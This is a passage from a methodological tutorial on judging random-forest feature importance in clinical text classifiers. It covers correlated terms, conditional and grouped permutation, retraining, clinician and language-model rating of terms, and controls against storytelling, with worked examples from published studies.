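| Impurity importance | 0.17 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.50 |

If ten words shared the credit, each would score about 0.05, and a much weaker word without synonyms could outrank them all.

The same thing happens in real data. In scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a forest of 100 trees classifies breast tumors from measurements, many of which are strongly correlated. Its accuracy on test data is about 97%. Yet shuffling any one measurement lowers accuracy on the training data by at most 0.012, and the changes on the test data appear to be due to chance. The forest could not be this accurate if no measurement mattered, so the low scores can't be taken at face value.

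### When correlation raises a score

In the example, "dyspnea" could get a score of 0.5 because the word alone could determine the label, 0.17 because about a third of the trees use it, or 0 because a forest could do just as well without it. Much of the dispute over correlated variables is about which of these scores a researcher should want.

Strobl and colleagues argued in 2008 that permutation importance overstates the importance of correlated variables. They simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of 12 variables plus noise. The first four variables were strongly correlated (r = 0.9) and had weights of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The next four had weights of the same sizes but were not correlated with any other variable. The correlated variables scored much higher than their uncorrelated counterparts.

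This happens partly because a tree's first split compares variables one at a time, so a variable that merely accompanies strong predictors looks almost as predictive as they do. Later splits don't fully correct this, because a branch may not have split on those predictors yet.

Shuffling "dyspnea" breaks its link with the label, but also its link with "edema", and either break can lower accuracy. The ordinary shuffle therefore tests whether a term is independent of the label and the other terms together. Strobl and colleagues wanted to test whether the term is independent of the label among cases in which the other terms have the same values. They illustrate the difference with a study in which hospitals with more surgical complications also had higher mortality. The association disappeared once the analysts accounted for the severity of the patients' illness.

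Correlation can raise some terms' scores and lower others, so raised scores are compatible with the three words that scored zero. A term's score can rise because trees also use it as a stand-in for other terms. A near-duplicate can lower a term's score because the rest of the forest makes up for the shuffled column. Strobl and colleagues scored each tree separately, so other trees could not make up for it.

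Two years later, Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), including Strobl, questioned whether the extra credit given to correlated variables is a bias in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*. Using the same 12-variable model, they calculated that a variable with a weight of zero that was correlated with other predictors had a correlation of about 0.79 with the outcome. The correlation was −0.36 for a variable with a weight of −5 that was uncorrelated with the other predictors. The variable with zero weight would therefore be the better predictor if only one of the two could be measured. When no variable had any effect, correlation between predictors barely changed the unscaled importance scores.

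Nicodemus and colleagues concluded that the extra importance given to correlated predictors is useful in some studies and misleading in others. It may help a geneticist scanning the whole genome, because markers near a causal variant are correlated with that variant and help to locate it. It can also help an analyst find words that predict heart failure, but it can mislead an analyst who wants to know whether the forest's predictions depend on a particular word.

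### Shuffling can create impossible notes

If an analyst shuffles the "chest" column but not the "chest pain" column, some rows will contain the phrase without the word. No real note can look like this, so the forest never trained on such a row. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, argue that such cases make permutation importance misleading. In their example, a model includes both sex and pregnancy, and shuffling the pregnancy column forces the model to make predictions for pregnant men.

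Predicting far from the training data is called extrapolation. A forest's predictions there depend on chance choices made while building the trees. In the chest example, a tree that splits only on "chest" treats the altered row as a note without chest symptoms, while a tree that splits only on "chest pain" treats it as a note with them. On real notes, the two trees would usually agree.

Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome from ten features. The first five had a weight of 1, and the others had weights from 0 to 1.5. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked them above the other three with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear regression kept the correct order. In a simpler test, only one of two correlated features affected the outcome. The forest's predictions were close to correct where there were training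 cases, but elsewhere they also varied with the irrelevant feature. As a result, the irrelevant feature received a positive importance score.

Later results differ on how badly this affects forests. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, predicted Boston house values with a linear regression that included interactions, a neural network and a random forest. They compared ordinary shuffling with a restricted method, which predicts each feature from the others and shuffles only the part left unexplained. In the regression, the restricted method lowered one feature's importance from about 220 to 0.72. The original score was implausibly high, since the variance of the house values themselves was only 84. The forest was "much less affected by extrapolation errors" than the other two models.

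A likely reason is that a forest averages values from its training data, so its predictions stay within the range of those values. The regression had no such limit, and it produced a prediction of −1000 while the researchers were computing SHAP values for a house worth 8.8 on the data's scale. A forest that classifies notes always predicts a probability between 0 and 1, so it cannot make errors this large.

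However, when Borgonovo and colleagues repeated Hooker and Mentch's simulation, ordinary shuffling gave two features higher scores in the forest after their correlation was raised from 0 to 0.9. Their scores stayed near 0.167 in the regression and the neural network. The researchers judged importance by what a feature adds beyond the others, and by that standard the scores should have fallen from 0.167 to 0.033. A limited range of predictions therefore doesn't protect a forest's ranking from the effects of correlation.

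*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) describes a test for whether importance scores depend on extrapolation, which an analyst can run before relying on them. The analyst adds a column of random numbers to the table and trains the forest. After shuffling a column, the analyst measures how far the altered cases lie from the training cases in the same leaves. If shuffling a feature moves cases farther than shuffling the random column does, the feature's score depends on extrapolation.

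The test worked in small simulations, but it broke down as the number of features grew toward 250, because all distances began to look alike. A table of 5,000 words has far more features than that. Foote and Krizanc suggest first compressing the table with a sparse form of principal component analysis, but the scores would then no longer apply to single words.

How accurate an importance measure appears also depends heavily on the standard used to judge it. In one simulation by Foote and Krizanc with six correlated and two independent features, ordinary permutation importance ranked the independent features last, while a conditional measure ranked them first. They treat the conditional ranking as correct. But if the outcome is the plain sum of the features, as in their first simulation, all eight have the same weight and neither ranking reflects that.

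### Conditional shuffling

The conditional measure that Strobl and colleagues proposed limits the shuffle to similar cases. For "dyspnea", it works as follows:

1. Choose the terms to hold fixed, for example those whose correlation with "dyspnea" is at least 0.2.
2. In each tree, use the splits on those terms to divide the out-of-bag notes into groups.
3. Shuffle "dyspnea" only within each group and measure the loss of accuracy.
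4. Average the loss over all trees.

In a simulation, the scores came much closer to the true weights, though correlated variables with small weights still scored somewhat too high. On a data set of 310 protein fragments, one property rose from 11th to 7th in the ranking because it was correlated only with unimportant properties. Two properties that had ranked above it had received part of their scores from their correlation with influential properties.

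Shuffling a word only among notes that match on a related word can change few notes. Suppose that of 100 notes, 38 contain both "dyspnea" and "breathlessness", 2 contain only "dyspnea", 2 contain only "breathlessness" and 58 contain neither. An ordinary shuffle of "dyspnea" changes 48 notes on average. Shuffling it separately among the notes with and without "breathlessness" changes fewer than 8 on average. Accuracy can then fall by at most 8 percentage points, even if the forest uses "dyspnea" in every tree. If the two words always occur together, the separate shuffles change no notes, and both words get an importance score of zero.

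Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider this just as serious as extrapolation. For a linear model with two correlated predictors, they show that the conditional importance of either one is

importance = β² × (1 − ρ²)

where β is its weight and ρ is the correlation. With a weight of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the importance is 0.19. An uncorrelated predictor with a weight of only 0.5 scores 0.25 and outranks both, although a change in either correlated predictor affects the prediction twice as much.

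Their alternative changes a predictor in small steps that stay close to real cases, and adds up the effects on the prediction. It gave rankings similar to those from ordinary shuffling when models extrapolated well, and more reliable ones when they didn't. The method is poorly suited to word columns. If a column records only whether a word is present, the smallest possible step is adding or deleting the word, which can create an impossible note.

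Conditional shuffling is also slow. Nicodemus and colleagues could compute it on only 500 of their 2,000 cases. With thousands of terms, it is practical only for a shortlist of them.

### Dropping terms and retraining

Retraining the forest without a term avoids the impossible notes that shuffling can create. The analyst deletes the term's column, trains a new forest, and records how much accuracy falls on held-out notes. Hooker and Mentch compared this method with conditional shuffling and with shuffling a column before retraining, and all three methods ranked the features in nearly the same order. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant after retraining, probably because the data also included the "feels-like" temperature.

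Retraining therefore gives correlated terms low scores too, which Hooker and Mentch call the compensation effect. In the example with three words that each predict the label perfectly, a new forest without "dyspnea" would use "edema" and "furosemide" and be just as accurate. Hooker and Mentch advise removing or shuffling pairs of features jointly and then retraining. In that example, though, removing two of the words still wouldn't reduce accuracy, so the analyst has to remove the whole group to see its importance.

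In *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed a measure that raises the scores of correlated terms. For each variable, they remove every variable correlated with it, then train one forest with the variable and one without it. The variable's importance is the difference in accuracy between the two forests. "Dyspnea", "edema" and "furosemide" would each score 0.5, because each is enough for the classification on its own. The researchers acknowledge that this can overstate a variable's importance somewhat, since the removed variables also carry information.

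One study removes variables instead of shuffling them because retraining on several shuffled columns harms the model more than retraining without them. With shuffled columns, all of the randomly chosen candidates at some splits may be noise. In one of the study's data sets, the difference became noticeable with three or more shuffled columns.

In data from 579 patients in an Indian liver study, an ordinary random forest gave almost no importance to alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that rises when bile ducts are damaged. The new measure gave the enzyme a considerably higher score. A faster version of the measure, which sorts variables into separate clusters, did not capture the enzyme's correlation with bilirubin and left its score near zero.

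Zhou and colleagues judge these corrections mainly by whether the new scores agree with medical knowledge. If an analyst adopts a corrected measure for that reason, they cannot then treat a medically sensible ranking as evidence about the classifier.

### Keeping one term from each cluster

To remove redundant measurements, the scikit-learn demonstration computes the rank correlation between every pair, clusters the ones that vary together, and keeps one from each cluster. A new forest trained on the remaining measurements is still 97% accurate, and shuffling a measurement now gives a meaningful score because no close substitute for it is left.

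These scores describe the new forest, not the old one. The demonstration code keeps whichever column comes first, and scikit-learn's text tools order words alphabetically, so it would keep "breathlessness" and drop "dyspnea". It is better to merge the cluster into one column that records whether any of its terms is present, and to list all of those terms in the ranking.

Correlation is not always a good guide to which words belong together. Suppose "chest" is in 40% of notes and "chest pressure" in 5%. Every note with the phrase contains the word, but the correlation between the two is only 0.28 because the word is so much more common. Suppose also that "fever" and "infiltrate" each appear in 80% of pneumonia notes and 20% of the others, and are unrelated within each group. If half of the notes are about pneumonia, their correlation is 0.36. A threshold of 0.3 would group "fever" with "infiltrate",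 although they are separate signs, and would leave "chest pressure" out of the group containing "chest".

Zhou and colleagues measure correlation among cases with the same label. Here, that correlation would be zero for "fever" and "infiltrate", so the two words would not be grouped. For phrases, the analyst can group each phrase with the words it contains.

### Shuffling a whole group

Grouped permutation measures how much a forest's predictions depend on a set of terms, without changing the forest. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CT Open*, used it on a random forest that predicted the results of clinical trials. Each text field, such as the eligibility criteria, entered the forest as 32 numbers. The researchers shuffled all 32 together, so that each field got one score, and averaged the loss over 15 runs. Shuffling text fields, including the endpoint description and the comparison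 treatment, caused the largest losses. The scores show which fields mattered but not which words in them.

Shuffling terms in the same order matters because it keeps their combinations intact. If 10% of notes are positive in the three-word example, shuffling the three columns together lowers accuracy by 18 percentage points. Shuffling them separately lowers it by only about 12, because most misplaced words end up alone in a note, where the other two-thirds of the trees outvote those that use that word.

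Shuffling terms as a group also helps detect reliance on rare terms, because shuffling one rare term changes few notes. If 200 doctors each signed 0.5% of the notes, shuffling one signature column changes only about 1% of the notes, but shuffling all 200 columns together gives 99.5% of them a different signature. A forest that relies on authorship would then lose much of its accuracy, even if no single signature ranked high.

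Larger groups tend to score higher because they contain more terms, so the analyst can compare each group with random groups of the same size and similar document frequencies. Shuffling a group together can still create impossible notes if related terms are outside the group. For example, shuffling "chest" and "chest pain" together while leaving the "pain" column in place can produce a note that contains "chest pain" but not "pain".

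### How an artifact can hide behind a clinical term

Suppose all the heart failure patients in a data set attend one clinic, and their notes make up half of the data set. The clinic's template adds the words "clinic", "protocol", "reviewed" and "scheduled" to each of their notes, and doctors also write "dyspnea" in each. None of the five words appears in the other notes. Of 100 one-split trees, 40 split on "dyspnea" and 15 split on each template word.

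The forest depends heavily on the template words, even though "dyspnea" has the highest impurity importance (0.20) and each template word scores only 0.075. At a hospital without the template, 60 trees would vote "no heart failure" for every patient, so the forest would never predict heart failure.

The remedies give different results for this forest because they answer different questions:

| Method | Question | "Dyspnea" | Template words |
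|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle one term | Does this forest depend on this column alone? | 0 | 0 each |
| Shuffle a group | Does this forest depend on these columns together? | 0 | 0.50 together |
| Shuffle among notes with the same related terms | Does the term help beyond the others? | 0 | 0 each |
| Drop and retrain | Could a new forest do without it? | 0 | 0, even together |
| Remove correlated terms, add one back | Could the term predict the label alone? | 0.50 | 0.50 each |
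| Keep one term per cluster | What does a smaller forest use? | 0.50 if kept | 0.50 if kept |

Only grouped permutation shows that this forest depends on the template, and it does so because the analyst put the template words in a separate group. Clustering by correlation would have put all five words together, and shuffling them would have lowered accuracy by 0.50 without showing whether the template or the symptom was responsible. The analyst should therefore group words by source as well as by correlation, with separate groups for template text, signatures and symptoms.

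Drop-and-retrain shows that the hospital could remove the template words without losing accuracy, though the existing forest still depends on them.

An artifact can also outrank the clinical terms. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulated an outcome that depended on two features with a correlation of 0.5. Three other features had no effect on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.8 with each other and with the two real causes. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the three irrelevant features had the highest impurity importance, because each carried information about both real causes. When all the correlations were 0.8, the real causes ranked first. A template phrase that doctors use for patients with either edema or dyspnea could outrank both symptoms in the same way.

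One remedy weights the cases differently at each split so that the feature being considered is no longer correlated with the others. This improved the importance ranking in simulations, but stronger reweighting reduces the effective number of cases and can make predictions worse. The method also requires training a new forest.

### A mistaken claim in a stroke study

Correlation between features can affect permutation importance, as the scikit-learn forest shows, but researchers sometimes choose the method because they believe it doesn't. In *AI-driven integration of imaging and radiology language improves stroke mortality prediction*, Alotaibi, Moustafa and Abualloush (2026) used logistic regression to predict hospital deaths among 3,999 stroke admissions. The model combined diagnosis codes, age, sex and length of stay with eight findings from radiology reports, such as hemorrhage, infarct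 and edema. They write that permutation importance "is robust to multicollinearity" and isolates the unique signal of each feature.

Hooker and Mentch prove that in an ordinary linear regression, a feature's expected permutation importance depends only on its weight and its spread, whatever its correlation with other features. But correlation makes the weights uncertain. If two columns are nearly identical, weights of 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0 and 1 give almost the same predictions. Importance is proportional to the square of the weight, so the corresponding scores would be in the proportions 1 and 0, 0.25 and 0.25, or 0 and 1. A slightly different sample of patients could change the scores from one of these pairs to another.

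The predictors in the stroke study overlap in this way. The diagnosis codes that identify stroke admissions distinguish bleeding from blocked arteries, and the radiology findings include hemorrhage and infarct. Edema and midline shift often occur together because swelling can push the brain to one side. Shuffling lowered AUROC by 0.091 for the diagnosis codes, 0.051 for edema and 0.046 for infarct. These figures measure how much worse this particular model performs with shuffled values. They do not establish the paper's conclusion that edema and infarct "contribute independent predictive signal".

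Retraining gives better evidence of what a finding adds. Including the radiology findings raised the AUROC by 0.058, from 0.558 to 0.616. But in a bootstrap analysis that accounted for demographic variables, the average gain was −0.002 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to 0.032), so it is unclear whether the eight findings together add anything to the structured data. To find out what edema adds, Alotaibi and colleagues would have to retrain the model without it, and then without both edema and midline shift.

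## Judging whether the important terms are clinically meaningful

The analyst now has a list of terms that the forest uses and that probably predict the label better than chance, but someone still has to decide whether they are evidence about patients. Two people who simply read down the list could easily disagree about whether the top words make sense. A repeatable judgment requires fixed categories, raters who don't know where each term ranked, and something to compare their answers with.

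### Seven kinds of term

Clinicians would accept both "orthopnea" and "CHF" (congestive heart failure) as evidence of heart failure. The first describes the patient's breathing, while the second repeats a diagnosis that someone has already made. Sorting terms into "meaningful" and "not meaningful" hides this difference, so it is better to use several kinds:

| Kind | Heart failure example | Likely reason it predicts the label |
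|---|---|---|
| Sign or symptom | "orthopnea" | The condition causes it |
| Test result | "low ejection fraction" | It measures how well the heart pumps |
| Treatment | "furosemide" | A doctor is already treating fluid retention |
| Label-restating | "CHF" | Someone has already recorded the diagnosis |
| Workflow | "cardiology referral" | Staff suspected a heart problem |
| Artifact | a clinic's template sentence | Most patients at that clinic have heart failure |
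| Unclear | "status" | Nobody can tell without reading the notes |

Treatment, label-restating and workflow terms usually enter a note only after someone has suspected or recognized a problem. Whether that matters depends on the classifier's purpose. A classifier can rely on "CHF" to find patients with known heart failure, but not to find undiagnosed patients, because their notes won't contain the term.

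Readers can also mistake a treatment for the cause of an outcome it predicts. In *Learning Latent Space Representations to Predict Patient Outcomes*, Rongali, Rose and colleagues (2020) predicted deaths among intensive-care patients from diagnosis codes, medications and laboratory tests. Their model gave a high risk score to scopolamine patches. Doctors prescribe these patches to terminally ill patients to reduce airway secretions, so they are a sign of palliative care and don't cause the deaths.

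### An autism classifier whose top term was "autism"

A term that restates the label can dominate a classifier whose word list looks excellent. *Development of a Machine Learning Algorithm for the Surveillance of Autism* (Maenner, Yeargin-Allsopp and colleagues, 2016) describes a random forest trained for the US system that estimates how many 8-year-olds have autism. Staff collect children's evaluations from clinics and schools, and clinicians spend 45 to 60 minutes per child checking them against the diagnostic criteria. A child can count as a case without a diagnosis on record, and about one in five cases has none.

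The researchers joined each child's evaluations into one text, removed punctuation and numbers, and stemmed the words. They kept every phrase of one to three words that occurred in at least 3% of the children's files. The resulting table contained TF-IDF weights for 13,135 phrases across 1,162 children from 2008, 601 of whom were cases. The researchers trained a forest of 10,000 trees and ranked the phrases by permutation importance on the out-of-bag children. They examined the top 175 phrases and used 90 of them in a final forest.

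"Autism" ranked first, followed by phrases containing "autism" and references to symptoms such as eye contact and social interaction. The researchers then tested the forest on 1,450 children from 2010, including 754 cases. Its classifications matched the clinicians' for 86.5% of the children, with a sensitivity (recall) of 84.0% and an AUROC of 0.932.

The paper also gives the percentage of children with an earlier autism diagnosis or autism special-education classification, separately for correct and incorrect predictions. Multiplying these percentages by the group sizes gives the forest's sensitivity for two kinds of case:

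| Cases | Found by the forest | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an earlier diagnosis or classification | 584 | 54 | 92% |
| Without one | 49 | 67 | 42% |

Among children whom the clinicians did not count as cases, the forest wrongly flagged 27 of the 56 with an earlier diagnosis or classification, but 48 of the 640 without one. A rule that labeled every child with such a record as a case would have agreed with the clinicians on 88.1% of the children, slightly more often than the forest did.

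These figures are consistent with a forest that responds mainly to earlier diagnoses, but they don't prove it. Children with an earlier diagnosis may have clearer symptoms. They may also have longer files, since the cases the forest found had a median of seven evaluations, compared with three for those it missed. Among children without an earlier diagnosis, the forest still flagged 42% of the cases and under 8% of the non-cases, so it also learned something else. It could have learned to recognize symptoms, or just the word "autism" in sentences such as "evaluate for autism".

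The 116 cases without an earlier record matter most here, because a simple search for existing diagnoses would miss all of them. The forest found fewer than half of these cases, which neither the AUROC nor the word list shows. An analyst can check any classifier the same way by splitting the held-out notes into those with and without a recorded diagnosis and reporting recall for each group.

### Rating terms on a scale

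Besides sorting terms by kind, clinicians can rate how closely each one relates to the condition. In *Comparing deep learning and concept extraction based methods for patient phenotyping*, Gehrmann, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2018) used such ratings for ten conditions, including depression and advanced lung disease, in 1,610 hospital discharge summaries. They compared a random forest, trained on UMLS concept codes that clinicians had already filtered for relevance, with a convolutional neural network, which learns from short sequences of words. They ranked the forest's codes by impurity importance and the network's phrases by how sensitive its output was to each one.

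The rating study had three steps:

1. For each condition, the researchers took the top five phrases from the network and the top five codes from the forest, 50 phrases and 50 codes in all.
2. They showed these to clinicians with only the name of the condition, and did not reveal which method had produced each item.
3. The clinicians rated the items from 0 to 3. The researchers collected 300 ratings, an average of three per item.

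| Rating | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unrelated to the condition | |
| 1 | Associated in clinical experience, but not directly related | Alcohol abuse, for psychiatric disorders |
| 2 | Related, but not a definite indicator | A medication |
| 3 | Direct indicator, or very relevant | A history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, for advanced lung disease |

The network's phrases were rated 2.44 on average, and the forest's codes 1.9. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because a rough calculation from the reported spread of the ratings gives a p-value of about 0.005, even if each item counts only once.

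However, the study compared phrases with codes as well as one model with another. A phrase such as "heavy alcohol abuse" includes some of its context, unlike a code such as "Heart". The clinicians commented that the phrases were specific and the codes generic.

Terms that restate the label also get the highest rating on this scale. In the forest's published list for alcohol abuse, the first five codes are "Victim of abuse", "Ethanol Measurement", "Alcohol Abuse", "Thiamine" and "Social and personal history". Thiamine is a vitamin that doctors give to heavy drinkers, and the last code probably comes from a section heading. None of the five is a sign or symptom. The network's first five phrases include "Alcohol Abuse", "EtOH abuse" (EtOH means ethanol) and "ETOH cirrhosis". The network's average rating may therefore be higher partly because more of its phrases restate the diagnosis. Asking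 raters to record what kind of term each one is, as well as rating it, would help show whether this is the case.

All the clinicians in this study had also helped label the notes. They knew what each label meant, but they had seen the same wording that the models learned from. Raters who did not label the notes would be more independent.

### Comparing terms with the definition of the label

A term can be relevant to a condition without meeting the definition behind the label. Gehrmann and colleagues defined advanced heart disease by findings such as a left ventricular ejection fraction of 30% or less, which means the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out at most 30% of its blood with each beat. Under their definition, a history of congestive heart failure or bypass surgery is not enough. Yet both conditions are among the most important features in the two models. The researchers explain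 that these terms also occur in many notes with a positive label. A cardiologist who knew the label's name but not its definition would have little reason to object to these terms.

The analyst should therefore give raters the labeling definition or the published diagnostic criteria. Raters name the criterion, if any, that each important term supports, then check whether each criterion is represented by at least one important term. For example, autism spectrum disorder involves both impaired social communication and repetitive behaviors or restricted interests. "Eye contact" relates to social communication. If no important term related to repetitive behaviors or restricted interests, the forest might be using only part of the definition.

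A criterion can also be missing from the important terms because the analyst removed numbers from the text, because its importance is divided among synonyms, or because the sign is rare. The analyst should rule out these causes before concluding that the forest doesn't use the criterion.

### Reading the terms in their notes

A term's kind can depend on how it is used in a sentence. "Autism" restates the label in "diagnosed with autism", but it might also occur in a parent's question or the name of a test. For each important term, the analyst can draw about 20 notes that contain it, half with each label and no more than one per patient, and record how the writer used the word. This sample can miss rarer uses. If one use accounts for 10% of the notes that contain the term, there is a 12% chance that none of the 20 will show it.

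The clinicians in the rating study found even a little context useful. They said "depression" was more helpful when one of the network's longer phrases placed it among other diseases, which suggested that it came from the diagnosis section of the summary. That context also shows that the term restates the label.

With some data sets, an analyst can automate part of this work. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) evaluates systems that assign medical codes, using notes in which the passages supporting each code are marked. An analyst could count how often each important term appears in a marked passage. A high-ranking term that rarely appears in one deserves a closer look. Even a good match would only be evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

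### How far raters agree

At least two clinicians should sort the terms independently, because one person's judgment may be idiosyncratic. The percentage of terms on which they agree is a poor measure by itself. Suppose each of two clinicians accepts 80 of 100 terms as meaningful. If they chose at random, they would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

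kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agree on 84 terms, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. In the autism surveillance system, clinicians who reviewed the same children's records agreed on 90.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.80. They had full evaluations and a written protocol, so raters who see only isolated words may agree less.

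Agreement is harder when annotators have to make fine distinctions. In *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes* (2022), two groups of annotators rated 3,813 text snippets as highly informative, informative or irrelevant to a medical code. The paper reports that the annotators struggled to choose between the three levels because the notes require specialist knowledge.

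Rongali and colleagues asked five physicians to rate 30 features from 1 to 5 for their relevance to the risk of death. Correlations between pairs of physicians' ratings ranged from 0.49 to 0.88 and averaged about 0.7. One physician gave a 2 to both "lactulose enema" and "encephalopathy" (disturbed brain function), which the other four rated 4 or higher. Leaving out this physician raised the model's average correlation with the physicians from 0.58 to 0.68. The researchers reported both figures; reporting only the second would have made the model look better by excluding the physician who disagreed with it most. It is better to mark disputed terms "unclear" until the raters have read them in context.

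### Language models as raters

A language model can sort the whole vocabulary, while clinicians have time for perhaps a hundred terms. *Classifying Unstructured Text in Electronic Health Records for Mental Health Prediction Models* (Cardamone, Olfson and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on 4,553 terms from the records of people who came to emergency departments with mental health problems. A psychiatrist and a psychologist had agreed on a category for each term.

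| Task | Terms | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Mental or physical health | 4,553 | 0.77 |
| 42 mental health categories | 846 | 0.62 |
| 19 physical health categories | 3,707 | 0.69 |

The last figure may be too high, because a language model had suggested categories for the physical health terms to the two clinicians.

Some of GPT-4's errors involve distinctions that this check depends on. It put 50 of 173 terms for respiratory disorders under respiratory symptoms, and 18 of 36 terms for bipolar disorder under mood symptoms. In this check, the same confusion would count terms that restate the label as symptoms. GPT-4 also underused catch-all categories, correctly classifying only 29% of the terms that the clinicians had called miscellaneous psychiatric symptoms and putting most of the rest in more specific categories. A rater with this tendency might assign a medical meaning to terms that belong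 under "artifact" or "unclear".

The tested version of GPT-4 dates from April 2024, and current models are much more capable, so these error rates are probably out of date. An analyst can measure a newer model's agreement with clinicians on a hundred terms before using it on the rest. The model also needs context about where the terms come from. GPT-4 classified "gunshot wound" as physical, while the clinicians classified it as mental health because they knew why the patients had been admitted. GPT-4 lacked that information, so Cardamone and colleagues do not consider its answer necessarily wrong.

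### Why almost any list can look sensible

With some effort, a clinician can connect almost any word to a disease. "Daily" could refer to the daily weighing that doctors recommend in heart failure. Geneticists face the same problem when a genome scan produces a long list of genes and they look up what each one does. Pavlidis, Jensen, Stephan and colleagues (2012) criticized this practice in *A Critical Assessment of Storytelling*. *Where there is life there is wishful thinking* (2013), a summary of their paper, explains that every gene has some link to an important biological process, so researchers can easily build a story around false positives. It adds that "no null hypothesis of what 'makes sense' exists".

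A physician can also find text convincing when no classifier chose it. In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) showed a physician snippets of discharge summaries and asked which ones explained a given medical code. Four methods each supplied one snippet for each of 100 codes, and the physician did not know which method had supplied which snippet. Three methods used trained classifiers to choose snippets, while the fourth picked the words most similar to the code's official description.

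| Source of the snippet | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' neural network | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Simpler neural network | 36 | 13 |

Word matching produced convincing snippets about as often as the best classifier, although the researchers excluded the roughly 12% of cases where it found no match. Logistic regression produced more convincing snippets than the simpler neural network, even though it predicted codes much less accurately (F1 of 0.272 compared with 0.419). The differences are small for a sample of 100 codes judged by one physician, but they don't suggest that more accurate classifiers produce more convincing text.

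Automated scoring can be just as lenient. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested software that describes the features inside language models and scores how interpretable they are. In many settings, features from models with random weights, which had learned nothing, scored about as well as features from trained models. The researchers recommend routinely comparing results with those from random models.

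A ranking of words needs a similar comparison. The analyst can set it up as follows:

1. Before anyone sees the ranking, clinicians write down the terms they expect and whether each should point toward or away from the condition.
2. For each top-ranked term, the analyst picks a control term with a similar document frequency. It can be a random low-ranked term or a top term from a forest trained on shuffled labels.
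3. The analyst mixes the two sets, hides the ranks, and gives the combined list to the raters.
4. The analyst compares how many terms the raters accept from each set.

Matching on document frequency matters because common words tend to be ordinary language, while many rare ones are technical. Suppose the raters accept 30 of 40 top terms (75%) and 22 of 40 controls (55%). The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 40, which is weaker evidence than the 75% alone would suggest. Some low-ranked controls may be genuine clinical signs. Using top terms from the shuffled-label forest as controls avoids some of this problem, since they rank high only by chance.

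A second comparison is between the top-ranked terms and the terms clinicians expect to matter. If clinicians list 30 terms from a vocabulary of 5,000, a random top 50 would contain 0.3 of them on average. Finding 12 in the forest's top 50 would be strong evidence that the ranking agrees with medical knowledge. However, it would not show how the forest uses the terms, and the clinicians' list may contain the name of the disease.

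Rongali and colleagues included low-ranked features in their rating study. They drew 30 features from the top 20, from ranks 20 to 50, and from the remainder, then shuffled them and hid the ranks. Twelve features came from a ranking for one patient and 18 from a ranking for all patients. For the single patient, important features tended to get high ratings. For all patients, the correlations between importance and rating were −0.19 for diagnosis codes, −0.43 for medications and −0.37 for laboratory tests. These figures are very uncertain with only 18 features, but the researchers plausibly explain that severe diseases are rare and so matter little across the whole population. Likewise, if a clinician rates "orthopnea" far above its rank, both the rating and the forest's ranking may be correct.

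Language models used as raters need the same controls. Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2024) tested several models on sets of genes in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*. GPT-4 gave zero confidence to its answers for random sets, but Gemini-Pro and Mixtral-Instruct confidently described functions that weren't there. *Gene Set Summarization Using Large Language Models* describes GPT's summaries as plausible "in a way that disguises limitations". The researchers found these limitations only when they compared the summaries with results from other methods.

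### Finding the direction of a term

Importance scores don't show whether a term raises or lowers the predicted risk, so a plausible term like "fever" could rank high because its presence lowers the risk. Next to the ranking, the analyst can print the share of positive notes among those with and without each term, but this shows only how the term relates to the labels. The analyst can add the forest's average predicted probability for the same two groups of held-out notes. If notes with the term are more often positive but get lower predictions, or the reverse, the forest has learned the wrong direction for the term or is responding to other words in those notes.

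Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient or Powerful*, prefer logistic regression for this purpose because its coefficients have signs. But a coefficient describes a term's effect when all other terms stay the same, which can be confusing if the table contains both words and phrases. Suppose the coefficients are 0.8 for "chest", 0.6 for "pain" and −0.3 for "chest pain". A note that contains the phrase has all three coefficients added to its score, which rises by 1.1 even though the phrase's coefficient is negative.

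A regression and a forest can also give similar directions for features' effects but rank their importance differently. *Acoustic Features of Sustained Phonation for Schizophrenia Classification* compares 15 measurements of patients' voices. The directions from logistic regression matched those from SHAP values for 14 of the 15, but the rankings by size hardly matched, with a correlation of 0.143. One measurement ranked fourth by the forest's impurity importance and last in the regression. The regression is therefore useful for checking direction, but it can't replace the forest's ranking.

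With more than two labels, a term's direction should be determined separately for each label. The label's frequency among texts containing the term should be compared with its overall frequency, not the frequency of the most common label. In the cancer forum data described earlier, 7.2% of posts are positive. If 20% of the posts containing "thank" were positive, the word would be a sign of a positive post, even though 80% of those posts had another label.

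### Two published readings

Ding and colleagues trained classifiers on 52,681 social media statements, 69% of which were labeled with a mental health condition such as depression or anxiety. "Depression" was the most important word for separating these from normal statements in a random forest and two other models. They take this as confirmation of the word's "centrality in identifying mental health status". But "depression" is also the name of the most common condition in the data, the label on 42% of the statements labeled with a condition. The classifiers may be recognizing people who already describe themselves as depressed, which would help little in finding people who don't.

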